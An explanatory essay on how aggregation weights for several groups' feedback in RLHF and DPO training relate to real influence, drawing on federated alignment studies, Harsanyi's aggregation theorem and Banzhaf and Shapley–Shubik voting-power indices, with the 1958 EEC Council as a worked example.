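# Aggregation weights and real influence when many groups train one AI model

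## How feedback from several groups becomes one model

Aggregation weights are numbers that set how much each group's feedback counts when several groups train one AI model. A group is any set of people whose feedback enters training together, such as a country, an age band or a hospital. A developer who gives Kenya a weight of 0.3 and Norway 0.1 presumably wants Kenya's feedback to count three times as much, but the finished model may not respond to it three times as strongly. Legislatures and international bodies with weighted votes faced the same gap between weight and influence long before language models existed.

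Combining feedback from several groups is a problem in pluralistic alignment, a branch of AI alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes this branch as treating human disagreement as part of the target, whereas ordinary methods treat it as noise to average away. The field's terms for three kinds of model come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). An "Overton-pluralistic" model lays out the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A "steerable" model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as a reference population would, so if half of a city's residents want many more car-free streets, half of the model's answers favour them. Weights matter most where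 one model must give everybody the same answer or the same mix of answers, and least for steerable models, since each group can ask for its own perspective.

### From judgments to a trained model

Most human feedback reaches a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. A model already trained on a large body of text writes two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Many such choices form a dataset of pairwise preferences. The developer uses this dataset to train a reward model, a neural network that scores each response, and then trains the language model to write responses that score well.

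The link between picks and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and the probability that a person prefers y to another response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

If two responses have equal scores, people are predicted to split evenly between them. With a gap of one point, 73% are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring response, and with a gap of two points, 88%. Adding five points to every score changes nothing, because the predictions depend only on the gaps. Training adjusts the network to make the observed picks as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of log(1 + exp(−[r(winner) − r(loser)])), which is close to zero when the winner scores far above the loser and grows as the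 loser's score rises above the winner's.

The formula assumes that everyone who gives feedback judges answers on one shared scale of quality, with some random error. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other because they hold different values. The best-fitting reward model scores the first answer about 0.41 points higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40) and does not record that the split came from a difference in values.

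The language model in training goes by the name of policy, because mathematically it is a probability distribution π over responses. Training starts from a base policy π₀ and looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when they coincide. Its job here is to keep the new policy from drifting too far from the base policy, and the number β, the optimisation strength, sets how loose the leash is. If training finds the true optimum, and if the policy can take any shape for each prompt, the answer has a closed form:

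π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its total makes the probabilities sum to one. This solution is optimal because, up to a constant, the objective equals minus 1/β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side, and that divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two are the same.

A few numbers show what β does. Take two responses that are equally likely under the base policy and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 1 the better one gets 52.5% of the probability, at β = 10 it gets 73%, and at β = 50 more than 99%. Halpern and colleagues draw the moral that errors in combining feedback which look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy. (Some papers use the symbol the other way round. In Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized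 Alignment Are Now Essential*, β multiplies the penalty, so that a large β means a cautious update. Here a large β always means a strong push toward reward.)

Solving the closed form for the reward gives r = (1/β) · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. A developer can therefore put the policy itself into the preference loss and skip the separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

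### Where the groups come in

This pipeline combines feedback from several groups, even though no part of it refers to groups. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns several groups' feedback into one training signal or one model, and An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that loss functions act as implicit aggregation rules. Under ideal conditions, for example, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. The choice of rule matters even when everyone has the same weight. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three respectable voting methods, applied to the same ballots, each put a different option first.

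Groups can take part without handing over their data. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed federated learning, which leaves training data on people's phones and builds a shared model from updates that each phone computes. The same approach can work for groups. A hospital, for example, can keep its clinicians' judgments in house, where Jiang and colleagues argue that privacy law may well require them to stay. A central server receives either updated parameters (the numbers inside the network) or rewards. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used rewards in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. In their system, the server's model answers survey questions, and the server sends the answers to every group. Each group scores the answers with its own local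 predictor, and the server merges the scores into one reward for the next training step. Their groups were the countries in a collection of Pew Research Center surveys with 2,554 questions, and they used a small model with two billion parameters.

### Three places for a weight

A weight can enter at the data. Let group i contribute nᵢ comparisons, and let Lᵢ(θ) be the average loss on them for a model with parameters θ. Pooling all the comparisons and minimising the average loss is the same thing as minimising

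L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Lᵢ(θ), with wᵢ = nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ.

So a developer who simply pools the data is already weighting the groups, with the most weight going to whoever sent the most. Jiang and colleagues use this formula for a federated form of DPO. The weights don't have to follow the amounts of data, though. A developer can choose any wᵢ that sum to one, which amounts to counting some groups' comparisons more than once and others' less than once.

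A weight can also enter at the reward, after each group has a reward function rᵢ of its own:

R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ(x, y).

The plain average that Srewa and colleagues tested gives every group the same wᵢ. They also tested rules that have no fixed weights at all. Under the minimum rule, R is the score from whichever group likes the response least, so one group carries the entire weight, and a different response may hand it to a different group. With the weighted sum, the closed form from above becomes

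π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β·w₁·r₁) · exp(β·w₂·r₂) · …

Each group multiplies the base policy by its own factor, and the group's weight wᵢ and scores rᵢ enter that factor only through the product β·wᵢ·rᵢ. Doubling all of a group's scores therefore has the same effect as doubling its weight.

The remaining place is the parameters. Each group trains its own copy of the model, and in each round t the server averages the copies:

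θ(t+1) = Σᵢ wᵢ · θᵢ(t).

In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used this method, known as federated averaging, with weights in proportion to each group's data. They trained a small network that predicts a group's survey answers and can serve as a reward model. If every group takes a single gradient step from a common starting point, averaging the copies gives the same result as one step on the weighted loss, because the steps add up. In practice, groups take many steps between rounds (six local epochs per round in *PluralLLM*, over 1,300 rounds), and each copy moves toward its own group's optimum. A network's output is also not a linear function of its parameters, so a 2% share in the average need not produce a 2% share in the behaviour. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging the parts of a reward model, cautions that "a fixed parameter-space weight does not imply a fixed functional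 contribution".

### Weight, influence and satisfaction

The wᵢ in these formulas are nominal weights, the numbers a designer assigns. The term comes from educational measurement, where people have long combined test scores and school indicators into totals. Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, contrast an indicator's nominal weight with its effective weight, which is its actual influence on the total. They compute the effective weight as the indicator's share of the total's variance, including covariances. Colorado gives student growth 60% of an elementary or middle school's rating and achievement 40%. But achievement varies more from school to school, and the variances and correlation that Shear and Nath report imply effective weights of roughly 53% for growth and 47% for achievement.

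Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration with a weight of one third each. If the three scores are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for seven ninths of the variance in the ratings. If the dean instead gives all three scores the same variance, but good teachers also tend to be good administrators (a correlation of 0.7), the effective weight of publications drops to 23%, compared with 39% each for teaching and administration.

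The lesson about variance applies directly to training. If two groups each have a nominal weight of 0.5, but one scores responses from 0 to 10 and the other from 0 to 1, the result is the same as scoring on a common scale with weights of 0.91 and 0.09. The lesson about correlation applies less well. A measure based on covariance credits each item with part of the contribution of the items it correlates with, but an extra point for teaching adds a third of a point to the dean's total whatever teaching correlates with. For a model trained on feedback from several groups, it is clearer to define effective weight as the weight a group's reward or objective actually carries in what training optimises, and to treat the effect on the finished model separately.

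A group's influence is how much the trained model's behaviour would change if the group's feedback changed. In principle, one can measure it by training the model twice, once with the group's real feedback and once with that feedback reversed or removed, and comparing the two policies. A group's satisfaction is how well the model's behaviour fits the group's preferences, whether or not its feedback contributed to that fit.

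A group can be fully satisfied with a model it had no influence on. Suppose three countries with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 all want a model to cite its sources, and the developer labels each pair of responses by weighted majority vote before training. (Labelling by majority is common, according to Halpern and colleagues.) The country with a weight of 0.2 gets the model it wants, but the labels, and so the model, would have been the same if it had reversed all its judgments about citing sources. A group can also influence a model and still get little of what it wants. For example, a group that alone wants short answers may shift a model's answers from very long to fairly long.

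Political theorists distinguished power from luck decades ago. Brian Barry, whom *power and luck* (2012) quotes, defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" and tied power to the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) expresses his idea as an identity that holds for every yes-or-no voting rule and every pattern of voting: a voter's probability of getting the result they voted for equals their probability of being decisive for it plus their probability of getting it without being decisive. For example, three equal voters who toss coins and decide by majority are each decisive half the time and on the winning side three quarters of the time. If they always agree, they always win and none of them is ever decisive, even though the voting rule and the weights are the same.

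### What does 2% buy?

In one example, three groups train one assistant together, with nominal weights of 0.49 each for A and B and 0.02 for C. If the weights are applied to the data, A and B each supply 4,900 of 10,000 comparisons and C supplies 200. The Mathematics Democracy Institute uses the same proportions for a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds two. C's weight might give it a fiftieth of the influence over the assistant's behaviour, none, or as much as A has with 0.49. C's influence might also depend on whether A and B agree and on how large β is.

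Views also differ on how much influence C should have. The simplest is that a group's weight should equal its share of the people or the data, so a weight of 0.02 is fair if C has 2% of them. *PluralLLM* follows this pattern by weighting groups by the size of their data. Another view, from the study of weighted voting, is that weights should be set so that each group's voting power, the chance that its vote decides the result, is proportional to its population. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) represents a third view, that weights should change during training, rising for groups the model serves badly, until it serves every group equally well. The view closest to distributional pluralism is that each group should get its share of the model's behaviour. If everyone in C wants an answer that nobody in A or B wants, about one response in fifty should give that answer.

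## The view that a group's weight should equal its share of people or data

On the simplest view, a group with 30% of the people, or 30% of the comparisons, should have a weight of 0.3. Anyone who has the counts can recompute these weights, so a group that suspects the developer of tampering can check them without access to the model. The rival views require more information, such as a model of how the other groups vote or measurements of how well each group is doing partway through training.

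Proportional weights also treat people equally. Suppose group g has n_g of the N people, and Lᵢ is the average loss on person i's comparisons. If the group's loss is the average over its members and its weight is n_g/N, the total is

Σ_g (n_g/N) · (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} Lᵢ = (1/N) · Σᵢ Lᵢ.

If each group's weight is its share of the N people, the group sizes cancel and each person counts for 1/N, however the developer divides people into groups. If the weights follow the data instead, the same algebra makes every comparison count equally. The two versions agree only when everyone supplies the same number of comparisons.

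### Weighting by the amount of data

*PluralLLM*, by Srewa and colleagues, sets each group's weight to its share of all the data points. Each data point pairs a survey question and an answer with the probability that the group prefers that answer, so a group's weight depends on its number of survey items, not its number of people. Two countries that answered the same questions would get the same weight, even if one had a billion people and the other had a million.

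The reported results are good, but they have little to do with the weights. Srewa and colleagues compared federated training with central training of the same predictor. The federated version converged after 634 rounds and the central one after 1,180 epochs. They describe this as 46% faster, but each round included six local epochs, so every group made about 3,800 passes over its data and the saving is in communication. On groups that had taken no part in training, the federated version's mean alignment score was about 4% higher.

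Their fairness index, 1/(1 + CoV²), was close to 1 for both versions. CoV is the standard deviation of the groups' alignment scores divided by their mean. The index stays high even when scores differ noticeably, so two groups with scores of 0.6 and 0.8 would get 0.98. Every run used data-size weights, so the experiment can't show whether they are better or worse than any others.

### When a small group supplies most of the data

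Data shares can drift a long way from population shares. Imagine a city where students make up a tenth of the residents but are easy to recruit and have time to spare:

| | Share of residents | Raters | Comparisons per rater | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 10% | 400 | 60 | 67% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 600 | 20 | 33% |

Data-size weighting gives the students two thirds of the weight. If all of them prefer answer A and everyone else prefers answer B, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the pooled data scores A higher by 0.69 points (the logarithm of 2). Population weights reverse the ranking, and B scores higher by 2.2 points (the logarithm of 9).

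The developer can correct this by weighting each student comparison by 0.15 and every other comparison by 2.7, but the result then rests mostly on 12,000 heavily weighted comparisons. By the usual rule of thumb in survey statistics (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), the 36,000 comparisons are then about as informative as 14,700 equally weighted ones.

Weighting groups by their share of people also requires deciding which people to count. *Weightless Votes* observes that American courts have never resolved whether "one person, one vote" protects persons or voters. A developer could likewise count all of a country's residents or only those who use the model, and the two counts may differ greatly.

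### Training on a representative panel

Citizens' assemblies deal with unrepresentative pools of volunteers through sortition, a lottery that picks a panel resembling the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies this to AI training in a method called DemPO.

In the imaginary city, a representative panel of 100 has 10 students and 90 others. Each of the 400 student raters then has a 2.5% chance of a seat, and each of the 600 others has a 15% chance. Selecting a panel is harder in DemPO, because its quotas cover seven attributes at once: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Many different panels satisfy all the quotas. The LEXIMIN algorithm looks for the lottery over those panels that maximizes the smallest individual chance of selection, then the second smallest, and so on. Two people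 with the same seven attributes always have the same chance.

The "hard" form of DemPO draws one panel of k people and trains only on their comparisons. The "soft" form keeps every rater and uses the chance of selection, πᵢ, as the weight:

L_soft(θ) = (1/k) · Σᵢ πᵢ · Lᵢ(θ).

Because Lᵢ is an average over one rater's comparisons, raters don't gain weight by labelling more. The soft loss equals the hard loss averaged over many lottery draws, because the lottery picks rater i with probability πᵢ and each pick adds Lᵢ/k. In the city, the students' soft weights add up to 400 × 0.025 = 10 out of 100, which matches their share of the population.

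Sana and colleagues tested both forms on PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographics, with 57,750 usable comparisons from 1,394 people. They set quotas to match US adults and drew the largest panel that could meet them, which had 145 people. They used DPO to train Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters on the full data, on the panel's data, with the soft weights, and on a ready-made US-representative subset of 230 raters. As the standard for comparison, they used a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 US adults had written and voted on in an earlier project. The models answered 3,000 questions about the clauses, and GPT-5.2 ranked the answers to each question five times.

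At every model size, the hard panel ranked first, followed by the US subset, the soft weights, the full data and the untrained model. At eight billion parameters, the hard panel beat the full data in 61.8% of pairings and the US subset in 57.6%. The soft weights beat the full data in only 52.0% (95% interval 50.6 to 53.4), though their advantage grew with model size.

The gap between 61.8 and 52.0 is hard to explain if representativeness caused the gain. The hard and soft forms have the same objective on average, so better weights should help both. The panel of 145 may have happened to suit the constitution, or the hard-panel model may have benefited from repetition. All models trained for the same number of steps, so the hard-panel model was trained on each of its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, and the full-data model on each of its own twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the panel model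 with fewer steps, so that its parameters moved about as far as the full-data model's, and the models ranked in the same order. Even then, the panel model was trained on each comparison about 12 times. A model trained on a panel of 145 drawn at random, without quotas, would have helped to separate these explanations, but the comparison of five models did not include one. It also matters that only 56 of the 145 panellists were in the United States. The soft result is the cleaner test of population weights, and it shows a small benefit.

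### Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums

All of this assumes that a weighted sum is the right thing to compute. The best-known argument for that is in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A model that answers a question one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time offers a lottery in this sense. If a person ranks lotteries consistently enough to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, there is a function, called their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, whose expected value reproduces the ranking.

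Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the theorem's conditions. Every individual's ranking satisfies the axioms, and so does the overall ranking. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Under these conditions the overall ranking must follow

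U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · uᵢ(x), with every wᵢ positive.

If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, the unanimity condition makes them equally good overall, so overall value can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages both each person's expected utility and the overall expected utility. A function that preserves averages in this way must be linear, and the unanimity condition allows its coefficients to be positive.

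The conclusion excludes some rules, such as the minimum rule, which has no fixed weights. It is also fairly robust, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a rule that slightly violates unanimity is still close to a weighted sum. But the theorem assumes that everyone shares the same beliefs about probabilities, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes in discussing how alignment researchers use it. It therefore does not apply to groups that disagree about how dangerous a medicine is.

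The theorem doesn't fix the weights. A utility function has no natural unit, so multiplying one person's utilities by ten describes the same choices. Dividing their weight by ten then restores the same sum, so a weight of 0.2 means nothing until somebody fixes the scale. Greaves, who otherwise defends Harsanyi, accepts that Harsanyi established "at most weighted utilitarianism". *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) argues that no version of the theorem can deliver equal weights without giving meaning to the scale of utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) cites Harsanyi to justify summing utilities but takes the weights as given.

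Harsanyi thought people could compare utilities well enough to set a scale. His example in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) is giving a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He conceded that such judgments are most often wrong about people from very different cultural and social backgrounds. When the groups are countries, their backgrounds will usually differ this much.

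One way around the problem is to fix the scale by convention. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds an axiom of anonymity, under which swapping two people's preferences changes nothing, and restricts which alternatives may affect a comparison. Everyone then gets equal weight, provided each person's utility runs from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best. If a group's members all agree, its total weight is therefore proportional to the number of members. This is about the closest the theory comes to a proof of population weights.

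The result, though, depends heavily on which alternatives count as worst and best. Peitler and Schlag borrow a case with five children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only alternatives on the scale, the extra toy is worth a full point to each of the four, and x wins by four to one. If the scale also includes outcomes in which the other children die, the extra toy is worth almost nothing and y wins. A dataset that records only which of two responses each person preferred resembles the first scale.

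Even with a common scale, pooling comparisons doesn't produce Harsanyi's sum. Suppose one person favours answer A by 4 points and three people favour B by 1 point each. The sum favours A by 4 to 3. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first person picks A 98% of the time and the others each pick it 27% of the time, so A wins only 45% of the pooled comparisons and the reward model ranks B higher. The theorem therefore supports weighting rewards more directly than weighting data.

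### How people rate equal and unequal power

If theory does not settle the weights, it is worth asking people which ones they accept. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues put this question to 114 US residents on a platform called InclusiveAI. Participants discussed an AI model's description of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate, then voted on four ways to improve it. Everyone had the same number of tokens in two of the four groups, while a fifth of the participants held 80% of the tokens in the other two. Half the groups used "weighted" voting, where each token is a vote, and half used quadratic voting, where four tokens give two votes and nine give three.

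Quadratic voting removes much of the advantage of holding more tokens. In a group of 30 with the 20/80 split, six people each hold 16 times as many tokens as each of the other 24. If everyone spends all their tokens on one option, those six cast 80% of the votes under weighted voting but half under quadratic voting.

Participants rated the process on a five-point scale, and the averages were close: 3.89 for quadratic voting with equal tokens, 4.17 for quadratic voting with the 20/80 split, 3.96 for weighted voting with equal tokens and 3.93 for weighted voting with the split. An unequal arrangement scored highest, but each group had fewer than 31 people, so the differences may be noise. Answers about specific qualities differed more clearly between arrangements. Equal tokens raised perceived political equality by about 0.8 points, and people who had equal tokens and quadratic voting were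 the least worried about unexpected outcomes.

These answers show how participants felt about the procedure, not whether the weights changed any decision. In all four groups, the average participant put the largest share of tokens on the same option, more specific facts. Equal votes can also fail to represent the population. In this sample, 51% of participants were Democrats and 22% were Republicans, so equal tokens gave Democrats more than twice the total weight of Republicans.

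### When a proportional weight buys no influence

The main objection to proportional weights is that a group can hold exactly its fair share and still have no effect. For example, if labels are decided by majority vote and two groups with 60% and 40% of the people each vote as a bloc, the smaller group never changes a label.

Defenders reply that weights govern the procedure, not the result. Someone who votes for the losing candidate in a fair election still has an equal vote, and the candidate loses because more people preferred someone else. The developer could guarantee the smaller group some influence under the same labelling rule only by giving each of its members more weight than other people, which is the inequality that proportional weights are meant to prevent.

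This reply works best when alliances shift, so that people who lose on one question win on another. It works less well for two fixed blocs of 60 and 40 percent. *Weightless Votes* also challenges it by arguing that an individual has no coherent interest in the "weight" of a vote, and that "one person, one vote" protects the political power of numerical groups. If that is right, a weight of 0.4 that brings no power lacks what makes weights worth having. The defender's best response may be to give up majority labels. If the developer trains on the individual judgments instead, the smaller group's dissent limits how far the larger group's favourite leads in the reward model, and that lead changes whenever members of the smaller group change their minds.

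## The view that voting power, not weight, should match population

A developer who keeps majority labels can still change what counts as a fair share. On this view, fairness depends on a group's voting power, which is the chance that its vote decides the result. Weights are only a means of producing that power, so the weights that give a group its fair share of power need not be proportional to its population.

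Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, worked out the view in 1946, when many people hoped that the new United Nations would grow into a world government. His paper had little effect. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, arrived at much the same measure of voting power in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work, when the US Supreme Court was requiring electoral districts to give citizens equal votes. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) describes several further reinventions and one forerunner, Luther Martin, a delegate to the 1787 convention that drafted the US Constitution. Martin feared that large states voting as blocs would have more than their share of power, and he tried to calculate how much more.

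Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, starts from the idea that a voting system exists to give each member some chance of affecting decisions. He measures that chance by considering every possible combination of votes and counting those in which the member could change the result by voting the other way. Members with equal counts have equal power, whatever their weights. The count measures only the power that the rules give each member. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state has as much voting power as their neighbours, but loses elections because of how those neighbours choose to vote. Banzhaf argues that only inequalities built into the rules bear on whether the system is fair.

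### Counting pivotal votes

A weighted voting game consists of a quota and a list of weights, written [q; w₁, …, wₙ]. Each voter says yes or no, and a proposal passes if the yes weights add up to q or more. Voter i is pivotal for a set S of other voters if S falls short of the quota alone but reaches it with i:

w(S) < q ≤ w(S) + wᵢ,

where w(S) is the total weight of S. The other n − 1 voters can form 2ⁿ⁻¹ different sets, including the empty one. The Banzhaf measure is the share of these sets for which i is pivotal, and the Banzhaf index rescales the measure so that it sums to one:

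ψᵢ = (number of sets S for which i is pivotal) / 2ⁿ⁻¹, and βᵢ = ψᵢ / Σⱼ ψⱼ.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. Voters join a coalition one at a time in random order, and the pivotal voter is the one whose arrival brings the coalition up to the quota. The Shapley–Shubik index φᵢ is the share of the n! possible orders in which that voter is i. If S has s members, then s!(n − s − 1)! orders put exactly the members of S ahead of i, so

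φᵢ = Σ s!(n − s − 1)! / n!,

where the sum runs over the sets S for which i is pivotal.

Suppose the three groups A, B and C have weights of 49, 49 and 2, and a response needs a weight of 51 to win a comparison. Any two groups reach 51, and no group reaches it alone. Each group is therefore pivotal whenever the other two disagree, which happens in two of their four combinations of votes, so ψ is 1/2 and β is 1/3 for every group. The second group to join is pivotal in every order, so φ is 1/3 as well. Under majority labelling, a weight of 0.02 therefore gives a group as much influence over the labels as a weight of 0.49. This result doesn't require A and B to have equal weights. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, use weights of 8, 7 and 2 with a quota of 9, and again any two voters win.

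The measure can change while the index stays the same. If the quota rises to 99, all three groups must agree. Each group is then pivotal in only one of four combinations, so ψ falls from 1/2 to 1/4, but β stays at 1/3. The index can be used to compare voters under one rule, but comparing a voter's position under two rules requires the measure. Felsenthal and Machover admit they once mistakenly used the index for both.

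Penrose reached the same measure by asking how often a voter ends up on the winning side. If everyone votes by coin toss, even a voter with no power is on the winning side half the time. To remove the part due to luck, he used ψ = 2r − 1, where r is the probability of being on the winning side.

### Luxembourg in the Council of 1958

The standard example of weight without power comes from the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. In the notation above, the game is [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

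| Countries in favour, apart from Luxembourg | Votes | Votes if Luxembourg joins |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy, Belgium | 14, passes | 15, passes |
| France, Germany, Italy | 12, passes | 13, passes |
| France, Germany, Belgium, Netherlands | 12, passes | 13, passes |
| France, Germany, Belgium | 10, fails | 11, fails |
| France, Belgium, Netherlands | 8, fails | 9, fails |

Luxembourg could change the outcome only if the other members in favor had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because all their weights were even. Luxembourg was therefore a dummy, a voter with positive weight who is never pivotal.

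Belgium was pivotal when the other countries had 10 or 11 votes in favor. This happened when two of the three large countries and the Netherlands voted yes, with or without Luxembourg. There are three ways to choose two large countries, so Belgium was pivotal for six of the 32 possible sets of other countries, and ψ is 3/16. For the Shapley–Shubik index, each of the three sets without Luxembourg has three members and contributes 3!·2!/6! = 1/60. Each of the three sets with Luxembourg has four members and contributes 4!·1!/6! = 1/30. The total is 0.15.

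| | Share of votes | Banzhaf measure ψ | Banzhaf index β | Shapley–Shubik index φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 23.5% | 5/16 | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| West Germany | 23.5% | 5/16 | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Italy | 23.5% | 5/16 | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium | 11.8% | 3/16 | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Netherlands | 11.8% | 3/16 | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Luxembourg's lost power went mostly to Belgium and the Netherlands, whose shares of power exceeded their shares of the votes. Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side half the time if every country had voted at random.

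Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, points out that the textbook version of the story is incomplete. When the Council acted without a Commission proposal, it needed 12 votes and the agreement of four of the six countries. France, Germany and Italy then had enough votes but were one country short, and Luxembourg could supply the fourth, which gave it a ψ of 1/32. Mayer also notes that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg worked closely together and may have settled a common position in advance. If they did so by majority, using their treaty weights, and then cast all five votes as a bloc, any two of them could decide the bloc's position. Luxembourg would be pivotal inside the bloc half the time, and the bloc would be pivotal in the Council 3/8 of the time, so Luxembourg's power would be 3/16, the same as Belgium's.

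### Influence over a decision or a share of a prize

For the 1958 Council the two indices nearly agree, but they rest on different ideas of power, which Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, call I-power and P-power. I-power, which the Banzhaf measure captures, is influence over whether a proposal passes. P-power is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning side divides among its members. Shapley and Shubik took their index from the theory of games in which players make binding deals about how to split a payoff.

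The American sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most collective decisions have no such prize. A bill affects everybody once it passes, and the winners can't divide its consequences among themselves. He allowed for exceptions, such as a party convention whose nominee will later reward the delegations that gave their support.

Feedback on a shared model looks much more like Coleman's usual case. If the labels make a model discuss drug doses more readily, every user gets that version, including the groups that voted against it. P-power also assumes that the parties can enforce deals, and raters who judge responses separately and cannot see one another's choices have no way to make them. The Banzhaf measure is therefore the more natural choice for labelling. The Shapley–Shubik index would suit a consortium whose members trade their votes for shares of the model's revenue.

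The Shapley–Shubik index can also be derived without any prize. Suppose that on each question all voters share the same probability p of voting yes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that exactly the members of S say yes, out of everyone except i, is p^s(1 − p)^(n−s−1). Its average over all values of p is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the same term as in the formula for φ. The index is therefore also the chance of being pivotal when opinions tend to move together, as they might if some responses are plainly better than others. Felsenthal and Machover accept this as a measure of influence but object that it treats voters as clones, which goes beyond what the voting rule itself implies.

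### The square-root law

So far each group has acted as a single voter. Penrose and Banzhaf cared about the influence of the people inside the groups. A member can influence the result only if the member can change the group's vote and the group's vote can change the result.

Suppose a group has N + 1 members, with N even, and votes as the majority of its members do. A member is pivotal inside the group when the other N split evenly. If all 2^N combinations of their votes are equally likely, this has probability

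N! / (2^N · ((N/2)!)²) ≈ √(2/(πN)).

The approximation uses Stirling's formula, m! ≈ √(2πm)·(m/e)^m. The large powers cancel, leaving only square roots. Banzhaf lists exact values for the chance that one member's vote is decisive in small groups: 50% for three members, 37.5% for five, 31.2% for seven and 27.3% for nine. The constant in his approximation is half what it should be, but this doesn't affect comparisons between groups. In a group of a million, the chance is about 1 in 1,250. In a group of 100 million, it is about 1 in 12,500, only ten times smaller.

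A member's overall chance of changing the result is √(2/(πN))·ψ, where N is the group's population, the first factor is the member's chance of changing the group's vote, and ψ is the group's Banzhaf measure. This chance is equal for everyone if each group's ψ is proportional to the square root of its population. Groups of one, four and nine million people should therefore have power in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3.

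Banzhaf used this reasoning to analyse the Electoral College, in which nearly every state gives all its votes for president to the candidate who wins there. New York had about 74 times as many people as Alaska, so a New Yorker had about a ninth of an Alaskan's chance of swinging their own state's result. But New York had 43 electoral votes to Alaska's three, which more than made up the difference. Overall, a New Yorker had 1.8 times the power of an Alaskan and 3.312 times that of a resident of the District of Columbia.

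If each group's power is proportional to its population, the square-root law implies that people in larger groups have more power than people in smaller ones. If one group has four times the population of another and four times the power, each of its members has half the chance of swinging the group's vote, but that vote has four times the power, so each member has twice the overall power. A developer who adopts this view has to decide whether to equalise groups' power per head or the power of individuals.

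The law also depends on groups voting as blocs. Banzhaf considered a plan under which each state would split its electoral votes in proportion to its popular vote. Every ballot would then shift a small fraction of an electoral vote, even if the rest of the state was not evenly split. The advantage would move to voters in small states, with an Alaskan's vote worth more than five times a New Yorker's. Under a direct national vote, everyone would have equal power.

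The same distinction applies to raters. Suppose one country supplies 100 raters and another 400. If each country submits one label per comparison, decided by a majority of its raters, then the raters have equal power only if the second country has twice the power of the first. If the developer instead pools every rater's judgments for training, the raters already count equally. Square-root weights would then make each rater in the smaller country count twice as much as each rater in the larger one.

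### What the coin tosses assume

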